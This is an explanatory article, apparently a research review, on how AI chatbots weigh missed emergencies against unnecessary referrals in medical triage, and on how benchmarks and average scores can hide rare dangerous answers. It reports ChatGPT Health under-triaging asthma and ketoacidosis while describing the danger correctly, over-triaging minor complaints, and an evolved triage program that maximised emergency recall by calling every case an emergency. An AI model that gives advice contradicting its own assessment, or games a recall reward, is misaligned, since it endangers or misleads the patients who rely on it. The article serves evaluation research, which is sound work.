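When the risk of a heart attack is 20%, calling an ambulance is the better advice if missing a heart attack is more than four times as bad as an unnecessary ambulance trip. In the invented figures, the harm from the no-ambulance answer was 26.4 per 1,000 people, 200 of whom were having a heart attack, or 0.132 per missed heart attack. If an unnecessary trip is as bad as a hospital readmission, which PSI 90 counts as 0.010, a missed heart attack is about 13 times as bad as the trip, and calling an ambulance is the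 better advice when the risk is above about 7%. At a 20% risk, the trip would have to be more than three times as bad as a readmission before staying at home became the better advice.

Dividing 26.4 by all 1,000 people instead of the 200 would be a mistake because it would count likelihood twice. The ratio would fall to 2.6:1 and the threshold would rise to 27%, so the patient would stay at home.

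Doctors have had this rule for decades. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer developed it, and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues write their version as $1/(1+B/H)$ in *The threshold model revisited* (2018). $B$ is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and $H$ is the net harm of treating one who doesn't, so $B/H$ is the cost ratio. $B$ counts only what treatment changes, so a heart attack that would end the same way with or without an ambulance adds nothing to it.

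The rule matches some of what clinicians do by instinct. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which can kill quickly, so clinicians may treat it even when it isn't very probable. By contrast, they want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. But Djulbegovic and colleagues write that few clinicians use the threshold model explicitly, because its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from the ones doctors act on.

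In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added the option of running a test first, which gives two thresholds. Below the lower one the doctor withholds treatment, above the upper one the doctor treats without testing, and in between the doctor tests. The easiest test for a chatbot is to ask a question. It could ask the heartburn patient about shortness of breath, and a "no" might lower the risk from 20% to 12%. If a missed emergency counts five times as much as an unnecessary referral, that answer would change the advice, so the question may be worth asking. If it counts ten times as much, the advice would stay the same and asking would only delay the ambulance.

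A reward that deducts $r$ for each missed emergency and 1 for each unnecessary referral is highest, on average, for a model that refers patients whenever the probability of an emergency exceeds $1/(1+r)$. Rubrics also imply a penalty ratio, even if nobody chose it. In the heartburn rubric, leaving out the advice to call an ambulance loses 10 of 25 points, or 0.40 of the reward. Suppose the rubric for someone who actually has heartburn contains 15 positive points and deducts 5 for an unnecessary trip to hospital. That mistake loses 0.33 of the reward, so the penalty ratio is 1.2:1, although the ratio of raw points is 2:1. The threshold is then 45%, and a model that learned this trade-off perfectly would advise a patient with a 20% risk of a heart attack to stay at home.

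### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, had tested how it judged urgency. They wrote 30 clinical scenarios, each with and without laboratory values, vital signs and examination findings, for a total of 60 vignettes. Three physicians decided how urgent each one was, using guidelines that, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), came from 56 medical societies.

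Each vignette ran under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and gender, whether there was a barrier to getting care, and whether the message contained an anchoring statement, such as someone playing the symptoms down. This produced 960 answers. For half the vignettes, the physicians had settled on a single correct level of urgency:

| Correct advice | Answers | Correct | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
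|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The product did best on cases of intermediate urgency. It sent too many people with minor complaints to a doctor and too few people with emergencies to hospital. When home care was the right answer and the vignette contained no measurements, the product recommended more urgent care than needed 95.3% of the time.

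The figure of 51.6% attracted most of the attention, but it represents 33 of 64 answers about just two conditions. ChatGPT Health under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, in 5 of 32. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta), and ChatGPT Health missed none of them in 128 answers. Across all six conditions, the under-triage rate was 17%. A reviewer quoted in the study's peer review file pointed out that the 16 variations had little effect on the results, so the product hadn't really faced 960 separate tests.

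The product's asthma answers are still worrying because they often described the danger correctly. One answer stated that the patient's flare-up "is unstable and needs prompt treatment" but advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. More medical knowledge might not have improved this advice, since the answer already recognized the need for prompt treatment.

### Did the answer format cause the failures?

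Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, attribute the triage failures that Ramaswamy and colleagues found to the way they prompted the product. The prompt required it to choose one of four letters and use only the information in the message, and barred clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote 17 scenarios and gave them to five leading models in two formats. One was the exam format, and the other read like a patient's message and allowed a free-text answer, which two language models graded. Correct triage rose from 63.6% in the exam format to 70.1% in the patient-message format.

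The effect was much larger in an asthma scenario where they changed only the answer format and ran each version 25 times. These are the numbers of answers that recommended emergency care:

| Model | Forced letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 | 25 |

So a forced choice can make some models look far more dangerous than they would if they answered in their own words. It is less clear that this happened in the original test. GPT-5.2 had to pick a letter, but it still chose emergency care in all 16 variants of the exact asthma prompt that Ramaswamy and colleagues used for the version without measurements. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse, though not obviously because of the format. Across the asthma and ketoacidosis prompts, it recommended emergency care in 13 of 16 variants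 without an anchoring statement and in 3 of 16 with one.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also took one variant of each original emergency and removed the format in stages. With the full prompt, models recommended emergency care in 6 of 10 tests. With only the patient's description and question, they did so in 4 of 20, and with the description alone in 1 of 20, excluding three answers on which the two judges disagreed. The samples are tiny, but the results suggest the opposite of the paper's title.

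A follow-up, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026), supports a more modest conclusion. It tested three small open models on 60 vignettes reconstructed from the original test. With patient-style messages, answering in free text instead of choosing a letter raised accuracy by 16.7 percentage points in one model and lowered it by 10.0 and 6.7 points in the other two. A simple classifier could distinguish emergencies from other cases using a model's internal activity while it processed the description, and did so about equally well under both formats. The signal was weaker when the model chose a letter. This suggests that a model's internal activity can reflect the urgency of a case even when its answer does not.

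The two sides also disagree about which way the test is biased. Ramaswamy and colleagues told reviewers that their error rates were probably a lower bound, because real patients describe their symptoms less clearly than physicians do. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that a chatbot can ask real patients questions, so the direction of the bias is unknown, which seems right. The test is good evidence that one product handled a worsening asthma attack badly in January 2026, but not that it misses half of all emergencies. The product has also changed since then, as OpenAI has announced a dedicated space for medical records (CBS News, *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*, 2026).

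### Measuring probabilities and decisions separately

An adviser who sends an emergency home may have thought an emergency unlikely, or may have thought it fairly likely and wanted more certainty before referring. The first adviser needs better medical judgement, and the second needs a different cost ratio. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, set out to separate the two using the vignettes from the ChatGPT Health test. They tested six models at three levels of reasoning each, in three steps:

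1. They gave the model a vignette and asked only for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, without mentioning costs or decisions.
2. In a separate query, they gave it the same vignette and asked for a yes or no on going to the emergency department.
3. They found the single probability threshold that best reproduced the model's decisions across all the vignettes, and converted it into a cost ratio.

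Reversing the earlier formula converts a threshold of $t$ into a ratio of $(1-t)/t$. A model that refers most patients whose chance of an emergency it rates above 25%, and few below, therefore behaves as though a missed emergency were three times as bad as an unnecessary referral. Only the ratio can be recovered, not the weight given to each error. The fitted rule generally agreed with 80% to 100% of a model's decisions, so the implied ratio is a fair summary of its behaviour.

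The main analysis used 576 cases, including 64 emergencies. ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of the emergencies and referred about 10% of the non-emergencies. The other models that Yamin and colleagues plotted caught 94% to 100% of emergencies by default and referred 12% to 28% of non-emergencies. Yet all the models ranked patients well by risk, with an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) between 0.95 and 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability of being an emergency than a randomly chosen non-emergency. The models in this range included GPT-5-mini, the small model that reportedly ran ChatGPT Health. Yamin and colleagues therefore attribute much of the under-triage to an implicit preference against referring people.

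Whether 48% and 10% is a bad combination depends on how much worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary referral. A hypothetical model at the worse end of both ranges would catch 94% of emergencies and refer 28% of other patients. On these 576 cases, it would catch about 29 more emergencies than ChatGPT Health and make about 92 more unnecessary referrals. It is the better adviser if a missed emergency is more than about three times as bad as an unnecessary referral, which few people would dispute for diabetic ketoacidosis.

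The trade-off is worse where emergencies are rarer. One case in nine was an emergency in this test. If only one message in 100 were, the same rates would mean about 39 extra unnecessary referrals for every extra emergency caught. A false-alarm rate that looks small on a benchmark can therefore lead to many unnecessary referrals among real users, most of whom are presumably not having an emergency.

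Yamin and colleagues then stated in the prompt, in ordinary words, how bad a missed emergency was relative to an unnecessary referral, and tried seven ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. Telling GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50%, without increasing unnecessary referrals. Across all the models, changing the ratio moved decisions along most of the curve, up to the point where they caught roughly 100% of emergencies.

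GPT and DeepSeek models mostly followed the instruction closely when they reasoned before answering. GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning and the DeepSeek models with none hardly changed their thresholds, however extreme the ratio. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved theirs in the right direction but not far enough, especially at ratios such as 100:1. When the prompt gave no ratio, the models' implied ratios ranged from moderately to strongly in favour of safety, and they shifted with the level of reasoning. A developer who switches models or turns down the reasoning to save money may therefore unintentionally change how many emergencies the product misses.

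Yamin and colleagues caution that a cost ratio doesn't explain the whole gap. At the same rate of unnecessary referrals, ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than decisions based on GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have. A different cost ratio moves a model along its curve, where catching more emergencies normally means more unnecessary referrals, but it can't explain a result below the curve. They suggest that the product may not have acted on one consistent set of priorities. The improvement in GPT-5-mini fits this suggestion, since a change of priorities alone would usually have led to some extra referrals.

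Their second caveat is that nobody can now reproduce the product Ramaswamy and colleagues tested, because that version is no longer available and OpenAI hasn't disclosed its instructions or safeguards. Yamin and colleagues also asked a different question. They offered yes or no, while the original prompt included the option of a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours, which an uncertain model may choose as a seemingly safe compromise.

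The AUROC figures also call for some caution because the 64 emergencies are the same asthma and ketoacidosis cases as before. In a larger analysis, which counted 640 of 1,248 cases as emergencies, the models with high reasoning had lower but still good AUROCs of between 0.88 and 0.94. Most of the added emergencies were cases where the physicians had been unsure whether the patient needed the emergency department or a doctor within a day or two, so some of the "missed" emergencies got advice the physicians had called acceptable.

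A model that ranks patients well can still give wrong probabilities. Most of the models were poorly calibrated, meaning their probabilities didn't match how often emergencies occurred. Suppose a model assigns a 40% probability of an emergency to each patient in a group, but only 10% of them have one. At a cost ratio of 5:1, the threshold for referral is 16.7%, so the model would refer them all even though their actual risk is below the threshold. Yamin and colleagues propose that a hospital review a modest sample of its own cases, choose its cost ratio, and find the cut-off on the model's scale that gives the lowest total cost. This works as long as the ranking stays good and the patient population doesn't change much.

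### Penalising under-triage more heavily

Prompts change a model's decisions without retraining it. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRS-Triage*, put the cost ratio into training. Their system is a classifier and not a chatbot. It predicts which of five urgency levels an emergency patient belongs to, from vital signs, other intake data and a short note of the complaint. The penalty for an error is the number of levels by which the prediction is wrong, multiplied by a larger factor if the prediction is too low. They trained it with four ratios between the factors. These are the results on MIMIC-IV-ED, a dataset of 418,100 emergency visits:

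| Penalty ratio | Under-triage | Over-triage | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 12.6% | 0.744 |
| 2 | 10.8% | 14.1% | 0.743 |
| 3 | 9.6% | 15.1% | 0.742 |
| 5 | 8.0% | 18.5% | 0.734 |

Macro-F1, an accuracy score that gives each urgency level equal weight, hardly fell as the ratio rose to 3, which Qiang and colleagues chose as a practical compromise. Raising the ratio from 1 to 3 added about 0.7 over-triaged patients for each under-triaged patient avoided, while raising it from 3 to 5 added 2.1. A second hospital dataset showed the same pattern.

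Macro-F1 is an odd basis for the choice, though, because it ignores the direction of an error. Someone who thinks under-triage is three times as bad as over-triage should accept up to three extra over-triaged patients for each under-triaged one avoided, and 2.1 is within that limit. If every error counts as one level and under-triage is weighted three times as heavily, the classifier trained with a ratio of 5 has a slightly lower weighted error total than the one trained with a ratio of 3 (42.5 against 43.9 per 100 patients). A likely reason is that the penalty was only one of several terms in the training objective, and the main classification term didn't distinguish between the two directions. The ratio in the finished model's behaviour can therefore differ from the one in its training objective, so a developer has to measure it.

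CRS-Triage can also decline to predict when its confidence is low. When it handed over the least confident fifth of cases, under-triage among the rest was 4.7%, compared with 9.6% when it judged every case. This is similar to Pauker and Kassirer's middle zone, with review by a nurse or doctor in place of the test. A chatbot talking to someone alone at home can hand over an uncertain case only by making a referral that may be unnecessary.

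Selection can have the same effect as training. Sviridov, Oskin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines*, had a language model repeatedly rewrite small programs that query another model about urgency, and kept those that scored best. The score combined accuracy with emergency recall, the share of emergencies a program recognised. On 45 vignettes, the best program raised emergency recall from 0.60 to 0.97 and accuracy from 77.3% to 87.1%, and it recognised non-emergencies and self-care cases only slightly less often than before.

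This apparent gain, with almost no drawback, was measured on the same 45 vignettes used for selection. On vignettes from another source, the program caught every emergency, but its extra caution led it to over-triage many non-emergencies, so its accuracy was 75.1%.

Sviridov and colleagues selected another program on hospital records, using a score that counted a patient placed one urgency level too high as correct and gave extra credit for recognising the most urgent cases. The program recognised 79.8% of those cases, against 30.4% for the best hand-written program. When they moved it to vignettes that often gave no blood pressure, it called every case an emergency. One of its rules treated a missing blood pressure as zero, which would be an emergency. A model that sends everyone to hospital has perfect emergency recall, so a reward for emergency recall needs to be paired with a penalty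 for unnecessary referrals and with test cases where staying at home is the right advice.

### What unnecessary referrals cost

Much of the harm from an unnecessary referral falls on people other than the referred patient, who goes home healthy. Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026), in *ELICITED*, note that over-triage can take staff attention, treatment spaces, monitoring and diagnostic tests away from other patients. In a study they cite of more than five million emergency visits, 32.2% of patients got the wrong urgency level but only 3.3% of all patients were under-triaged, so emergency departments over-triaged about nine patients for each one they under-triaged. One would expect such a ratio if staff consider under-triage much worse, but it doesn't show how much worse, because the ratio also depends on how many patients are in doubt.

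Each false alarm does more harm as false alarms become more common, because a patient with heartburn who would delay hardly anyone in a half-empty emergency department may delay someone with a real heart attack in a full one. Chatbots could add many false alarms. According to Mount Sinai, OpenAI reported that about 40 million people a day used ChatGPT Health to seek health information. If 1% of them described new symptoms that weren't an emergency, each percentage-point rise in the rate of unnecessary referrals would send 4,000 more people to hospital every day, assuming they followed the advice.

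Patients may also be billed for a needless visit, lose a day's work, or have tests that find a harmless abnormality and lead to more tests. Someone whom a chatbot has twice sent to hospital for indigestion may ignore its next warning.

There is little direct evidence on how often ignored warnings or crowding caused by chatbots harm anyone, but even a guess limits how much more heavily a missed emergency should be weighted than an unnecessary referral. Suppose one unnecessary referral in 50 leads someone to ignore a later warning that was justified. An unnecessary referral is then, on average, at least a fiftieth as harmful as a missed emergency, so the ratio can't be higher than 50:1, however terrible a missed emergency is. The same limit applies if one extra patient in 50 delays another patient's treatment so long that it amounts to a miss. A designer who picks 1,000:1 to be safe is assuming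 that fewer than one unnecessary referral in 1,000 causes such harm.

### Why no single ratio suits every setting

Yamin and colleagues list parties who could reasonably want different trade-offs: a crowded city emergency department, a remote clinic, an anxious parent at midnight and a public body that pays for care. It isn't always obvious whether a setting calls for a higher or lower cost ratio. A referral from a remote clinic may mean a long and expensive transfer, which lowers the ratio, but a patient whose condition worsens there is hours from help, which raises it.

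Patients also differ in how much the harm of treatment matters to them compared with the harm of the disease, so Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply the harm of treatment by a number for this. If the heartburn patient has no insurance and minds an unnecessary trip three times as much as most people, the ratio of 13:1 falls to about 4.4:1 and the threshold rises from 7% to about 19%. An ambulance is still slightly the better choice at a 20% risk.

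The medical condition matters too. "Emergency" covers both a heart attack and a badly broken wrist, and a missed heart attack is far worse. The formula can handle this if each possible emergency has its own probability and cost:

$$\sum_i p_i C_i>\Big(1-\sum_i p_i\Big)C_U$$

A 3% chance of something fatal may then justify a referral when a 30% chance of a broken wrist doesn't. The severity grades supply the $C_i$. A reward with a single ratio for all emergencies doesn't train a model to be more cautious about chest pain than about a sore wrist.

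A developer still has to choose a ratio, because a model without a stated one behaves as though it had one. Omission bias in a model would have much the same effect as a lower ratio. Yamin and colleagues recommend that a system ask about priorities when they are unclear, or else use a clearly stated default that favours safety. An anxious person with chest pain shouldn't have to answer questions about ratios, so a consumer chatbot will mostly need the default. A hospital can choose its own ratio in advance. If a model serves both, its developer could state different ratios in the training prompts and have the reward penalise errors by the ratio in each prompt, so that the model learns to follow whichever ratio it is given.

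## When an average score hides rare dangerous answers

Developers usually summarize a medical model's performance by its average score across all the cases in a benchmark. That average can rise because a thousand answers each got slightly better, even if a handful became dangerous. How much this matters depends on how many points a dangerous answer loses and how rare such answers are.

### Better scores, more harm

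The argument against relying on averages runs as follows:

1. Quality scores have a floor and a ceiling. On a scale from 0 to 1, even the worst answer can lose only one point.
2. Harm has no such limit. An answer that leads to a death may do thousands of times as much harm as one that leaves out a diet tip.
3. Severe errors are rare, so few answers lose the whole point.
4. Small improvements in ordinary answers can therefore outweigh the points lost on dangerous ones, and average quality can rise while expected harm rises too.

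Suppose model A scores 0.90 on each of 1,000 cases. Model B scores 0.91 on 995 of them and 0 on the other five, where its advice could kill the patient. B's average is 995 × 0.91 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.905, so B ranks higher. It would still rank higher with ten such answers, but not with eleven.

Diet advice is worth 0.08 in the heartburn rubric, so B could earn its extra 0.01 by including a tip of that value in just one more answer out of every eight.

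The argument doesn't need the claim that harm has no limit. If death is the worst outcome for a patient, as in PSI 90, the harm from one answer is limited. Even then, B gives 199 slightly better answers for every lethal one, so it is the more harmful model if a lethal answer does more than 199 times as much harm as each slight improvement prevents. In the invented heartburn figures, leaving out the ambulance was 264 times as bad as leaving out the diet advice, or about 2,100 times as bad as leaving out an eighth of it.

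Letting scores go below zero would not lower B's average enough to put it below A's. On the heartburn rubric, an answer that only recommended diclofenac would score -0.40 without clipping, and five such answers would leave B's average at 0.903. To bring B below A, each lethal answer would have to score less than -1.09. On a 25-point rubric, an answer that earned no points would need at least 28 penalty points to score that low, and HealthBench deducts at most 10 points for any one criterion.

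### The case for averaging

A defender of averages can reply that the problem is the scoring scale. If each answer's score were its true expected harm, the average would be the right measure, because total harm is the average multiplied by the number of answers. The model with the lower average would do less harm to the same patients.

In the example, suppose every 0.08 missing from a score counts as much harm as missing diet advice (0.0001 on the invented figures), and every lethal answer counts as much as a missing ambulance (0.0264). A's 1,000 answers do 0.125 of harm in total. B's do 0.244, with 0.112 from its ordinary answers and 0.132 from its five lethal ones. B's average harm is nearly twice A's, so ranking the models by average harm would favor A.

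This reply seems correct, but it leaves an ethical question and a practical problem. The ethical question is whether small harms to many people can together be as bad as a death. An average of harms treats 264 missing diet tips as equal to one missing instruction to call an ambulance. Someone who thinks one death is worse than any number of people having heartburn for a month would object to the average even if the scale were perfect. Health systems make such trades whenever they spend money on minor complaints, though that doesn't prove they are right to.

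Nobody knows the true expected harm of each answer, so evaluators have to use severity weights instead. When severe errors are rare, the choice of weights can determine which model looks safer.

### How much rests on the weight

Suppose the evaluators count errors instead of scoring quality. Over the same cases, A makes 100 mild errors and no severe ones, while B makes 40 mild errors and 5 severe ones. If a mild error counts 1 and a severe error counts *w*, A's total is 100 and B's is 40 + 5*w*. The totals are equal when *w* is 12.

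| Weight of a severe error | A's total | B's total | Safer on this count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 100 | 45 | B |
| 5 | 100 | 65 | B |
| 10 | 100 | 90 | B |
| 12 | 100 | 100 | Tie |
| 24 (NOHARM) | 100 | 160 | A |
| 264 (invented heartburn figures) | 100 | 1,360 | A |

Of the published weighting schemes compared earlier, only NOHARM's has a large enough ratio between its heaviest and lightest weights to rank A ahead of B. A benchmark with a ratio of 5:1 or 10:1 would rank B as safer, and readers might attribute that result to the models when it mostly reflects the ratio.

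The count of severe errors is uncertain too. If B made five in 1,000 cases, its true rate could plausibly be from about 1.6 to 11.6 per 1,000. The weight at which the two models tie would then be between 5 and 37, even if every other count were exact. So an evaluator could be confident that a severe error is 20 times as bad as a mild one and still not know which model does less harm.

### Severe-harm rate, worst of *k* and CVaR

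Several measures focus on the worst answers. The simplest is NOHARM's severe-harm rate, the share of cases with at least one severe error. In the first example, it is 0% for A and 0.5% for B, assuming A's answers lose points only on minor matters.

Measuring the rate of severe-risk answers requires no severity weights, but someone still has to decide which errors are severe. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) describes a test of ten models in which a jury of language models rated safety from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a raw score of 1 or 2 as a severe risk, then moved the cut-off to 2.5 after calibrating the scores against a panel. On the calibrated scores, the severe-risk rate was below 3% for every model and for the diagnoses made on the ward. The models appeared to do better than the ward, but all of them had some worrying scores. The rate counts an answer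 with three severe errors the same as an answer with one.

Worst-of-*k* scoring tests reliability. An evaluator samples *k* answers to the same prompt, keeps the lowest score, and averages these lowest scores over all the prompts. B's result depends on where its five zeros come from. If every prompt carries a 0.5% chance of a lethal answer, the expected result is

$$0.91\times0.995^{k}$$

which falls below A's 0.90 at three samples and reaches 0.84 at 16. But if B gives a lethal answer to the same five prompts every time, its worst of 16 equals its average, 0.905, and B still looks better than A.

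Real models seem to make at least some of their dangerous errors consistently. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had marked the options that could plausibly lead to meaningful harm. The researchers sampled each answer repeatedly and measured its stability, which is 100% when every sample picks the same option. When the models were given only the question, stability averaged 94.9% for correct answers and 87.8% for high-risk errors, so a model that picks a dangerous option will usually pick it again. The models also tended to fail the same questions. On each of the 15 most dangerous ones, between 18 and 33 of the 34 models chose a high-risk option.

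Worst-of-*k* also picks up variation unrelated to danger, since the lowest-scoring sample may be one that only omits the diet advice. According to DAIR.AI's summary of HealthBench, the worst-of-16 score of OpenAI's o3 is a third below its average, but that drop could come from dangerous answers or from merely incomplete ones.

Wu and colleagues also report each system's score on the worst version of each case. Every model did worse on reworded cases than on the originals, and weaker models lost proportionally more. A worst score can only fall or stay the same as an evaluator adds versions or samples, so two models' worst scores are comparable only if both had the same number of tries.

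Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average result within the worst stated fraction of answers. For B, the worst 5% of 1,000 answers are the five zeros and 45 answers at 0.91, which average 0.819. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, use an equivalent formula:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=q-\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\max(q-X,\,0)\right]}{\alpha}$$

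$X$ is the score of an answer, $\alpha$ is the chosen fraction, and $q$ is the score at the edge of that fraction. For B, $q$ is 0.91 and the average shortfall below it is 0.005 × 0.91, which is 0.00455. Dividing this by 0.05 gives 0.091, and subtracting that from 0.91 gives 0.819 again.

The table gives all these results for the first example.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
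| Average score | 0.900 | 0.905 | B |
| Severe-harm rate | 0% | 0.5% | A |
| Worst of 16, errors at random | 0.900 | 0.840 | A |
| Worst of 16, same five prompts always fail | 0.900 | 0.905 | B |
| CVaR, worst 50% | 0.900 | 0.901 | B |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 0.900 | 0.819 | A |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 0.900 | 0.455 | A |

Bourigault and colleagues prove that when failures are rarer than the chosen fraction, and every other result is the best possible, CVaR moves exactly with the average. If 0.91 is the best score B can get, this applies to B's worst 5%. Each additional lethal answer lowers B's average by 0.00091 and its CVaR by 0.0182, 20 times as much, while its credit for better ordinary answers stays the same. For B, then, choosing the worst 5% indirectly sets a severity weight, because it has the same effect as multiplying the penalty for failures by 20.

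CVaR also doesn't correct the scale, which gives a blank reply the same score as a lethal answer. Five blank replies to harmless questions about diet would each score 0, and B's CVaR would be 0.819, the same as with five lethal answers. An evaluator could calculate CVaR on expected harm instead of quality, but would then have to estimate the harm again.

The severe-harm rate is probably the best of these to report next to an average, because physicians can read every answer counted in it and dispute the grade. They can't easily do that with a CVaR of 0.819.

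### How many cases a rare error needs

A test that finds no severe errors can still leave room for quite a high rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that still gives at least a 5% chance of a clean result is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| Independent cases without a severe error | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
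| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

ChatGPT Health reportedly had 40 million users a day. If each of them got one answer a day, even a 0.01% rate of severe errors would affect 4,000 people daily.

Comparing two models is harder still. In the first example, model A made no severe errors and model B made five. If both were equally prone to severe errors, all five would come from the same model one time in 16, or about 6% of the time, so the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 0.5% and 0.25%, an evaluation would need about 9,400 independent cases per model.

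Those figures assume that the cases are independent, and benchmark cases often aren't. NOHARM has 1,100 tasks, but they are 100 cases in 11 versions each, and a system that gets one version wrong is likely to get the others wrong too. The usual correction for such clusters is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of versions per case and $\rho$ is the correlation between results on versions of the same case. Wu and colleagues report a correlation between about 0.5 and 0.85. The 1,100 tasks then carry about as much information as 183 independent cases at the lower figure and 116 at the higher. Ten rewordings of a case add less information than one new case would, and at a correlation of 0.5 no number of rewordings could make 100 cases worth more than 200.

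The best system's severe-harm rate was 2.9%, but with so few effective cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 7%. Wu and colleagues accounted for the clustering by resampling whole cases when they calculated uncertainty, and they found no significant differences among the four clinical tools.

Mistakes by the judge also matter more when errors are rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a severe error, and the judge catches every one but wrongly flags 1% of the safe answers. About ten of every 11 flags would then be false alarms, and the measured rate would be 1.1% instead of 0.1%. Physicians can remove false alarms with fairly little work by reading the flagged answers. Finding severe errors that the judge missed takes much more work, because someone has to read the answers it passed.

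*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) tested whether a model's common small errors can predict how many severe ones it will make, much as seismologists use small earthquakes to estimate how often large ones occur. Language models graded the answers of 21 open models to 10,000 general factual questions on a severity scale from 0 to 4. Wang fitted the seismologists' formula to each model's errors on easy questions, then predicted how many errors of severity 3 or more it would make on hard ones. The predicted and actual counts put the models in a loosely similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.44. But only four predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual count, and the other 17 were all too low.

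An evaluator can also make better use of a sampling budget by drawing more samples where failures are likely, then correcting the estimate for this oversampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The paper also illustrates how much a single sample can miss. When Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B answered each of 313 harmful requests once, each model gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 tries per request, Llama had given at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. These were requests for help with wrongdoing, not patients' questions, so we can infer little about medical advice from the percentages, but a medical benchmark that samples one answer per case can miss rare failures in the same way.

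Bourigault and colleagues warn that a small trial run can miss a rare outcome entirely. Samples allocated based on that run may then miss the dangerous cases. Better sampling also can't add a kind of patient that the benchmark left out.

### Do real rankings change?

Because an average score can hide rare dangerous answers, weighting errors by severity could change which model ranks first. The evidence that it does so is weaker than advocates suggest.

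NOHARM provides the most direct medical test. Wu and colleagues found that systems with higher main scores had lower severe-harm rates, as one would want, with a rank correlation of -0.96. Part of this agreement is built in, because the main score gives zero to any answer with a severe error. But removing both that rule and a correction for length barely changed the ranking (the two versions had a correlation of 0.99). If all these figures cover the same systems, the version without them must still have a correlation of about -0.91 or stronger with the severe-harm rate.

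So on NOHARM, a severity-weighted average hides very little about which systems are more dangerous. The weighting may be part of the reason, since severe errors count heavily even without the zero rule. Severe errors are also much more common on NOHARM than in the example, where B scored higher than A only if no more than 1% of B's answers were lethal. As models improve and severe errors become rarer, those errors will affect the average less, so it could become a worse guide to safety.

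Wind and colleagues report a case in which accuracy and danger rose together. They gave the models different kinds of reference material, including passages from a single search and a report compiled by a system that searched in several steps. The table shows averages over all 34 models. The share of wrong answers that were high-risk is calculated from the other columns.

| Material supplied | Accuracy | High-risk errors | High-risk share of wrong answers |
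|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 12.0% | 45% |
| Single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 40% |
| Multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 47% |
| Clinicians' notes with a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 47% |
| Clinicians' notes | 94.1% | 2.6% | 44% |

Multi-step search was more accurate than single search but led to more high-risk errors. It also led to more dangerous overconfidence, meaning risky wrong answers that the model repeated consistently when sampled again (8.0% against 5.7%). A hospital that chose by accuracy alone would have picked the multi-step system without noticing either increase.

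The difference in high-risk errors is only 0.7 percentage points, though, or between one and two questions out of 200. Two other safety measures moved the opposite way, as answers that directly supported something unsafe fell from 1.9% to 1.6% and answers that contradicted the evidence fell from 11.7% to 9.0%. Across the whole table, high-risk errors fall as accuracy rises, with that one exception, and make up a fairly steady 40% to 47% of wrong answers. The title's claim that safety and accuracy diverge fits that one pair of rows much better than the rest of the table.

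Outside medicine, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, compared average risk with CVaR for 11 models. Three language models judged the 11 models' replies to 901 socially sensitive prompts for bias, unfairness, ethical faults and unreliable claims. The researchers combined the ratings into a risk score with almost no upper limit. They argue that averages hide the worst behaviour, and report that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in tail risk.

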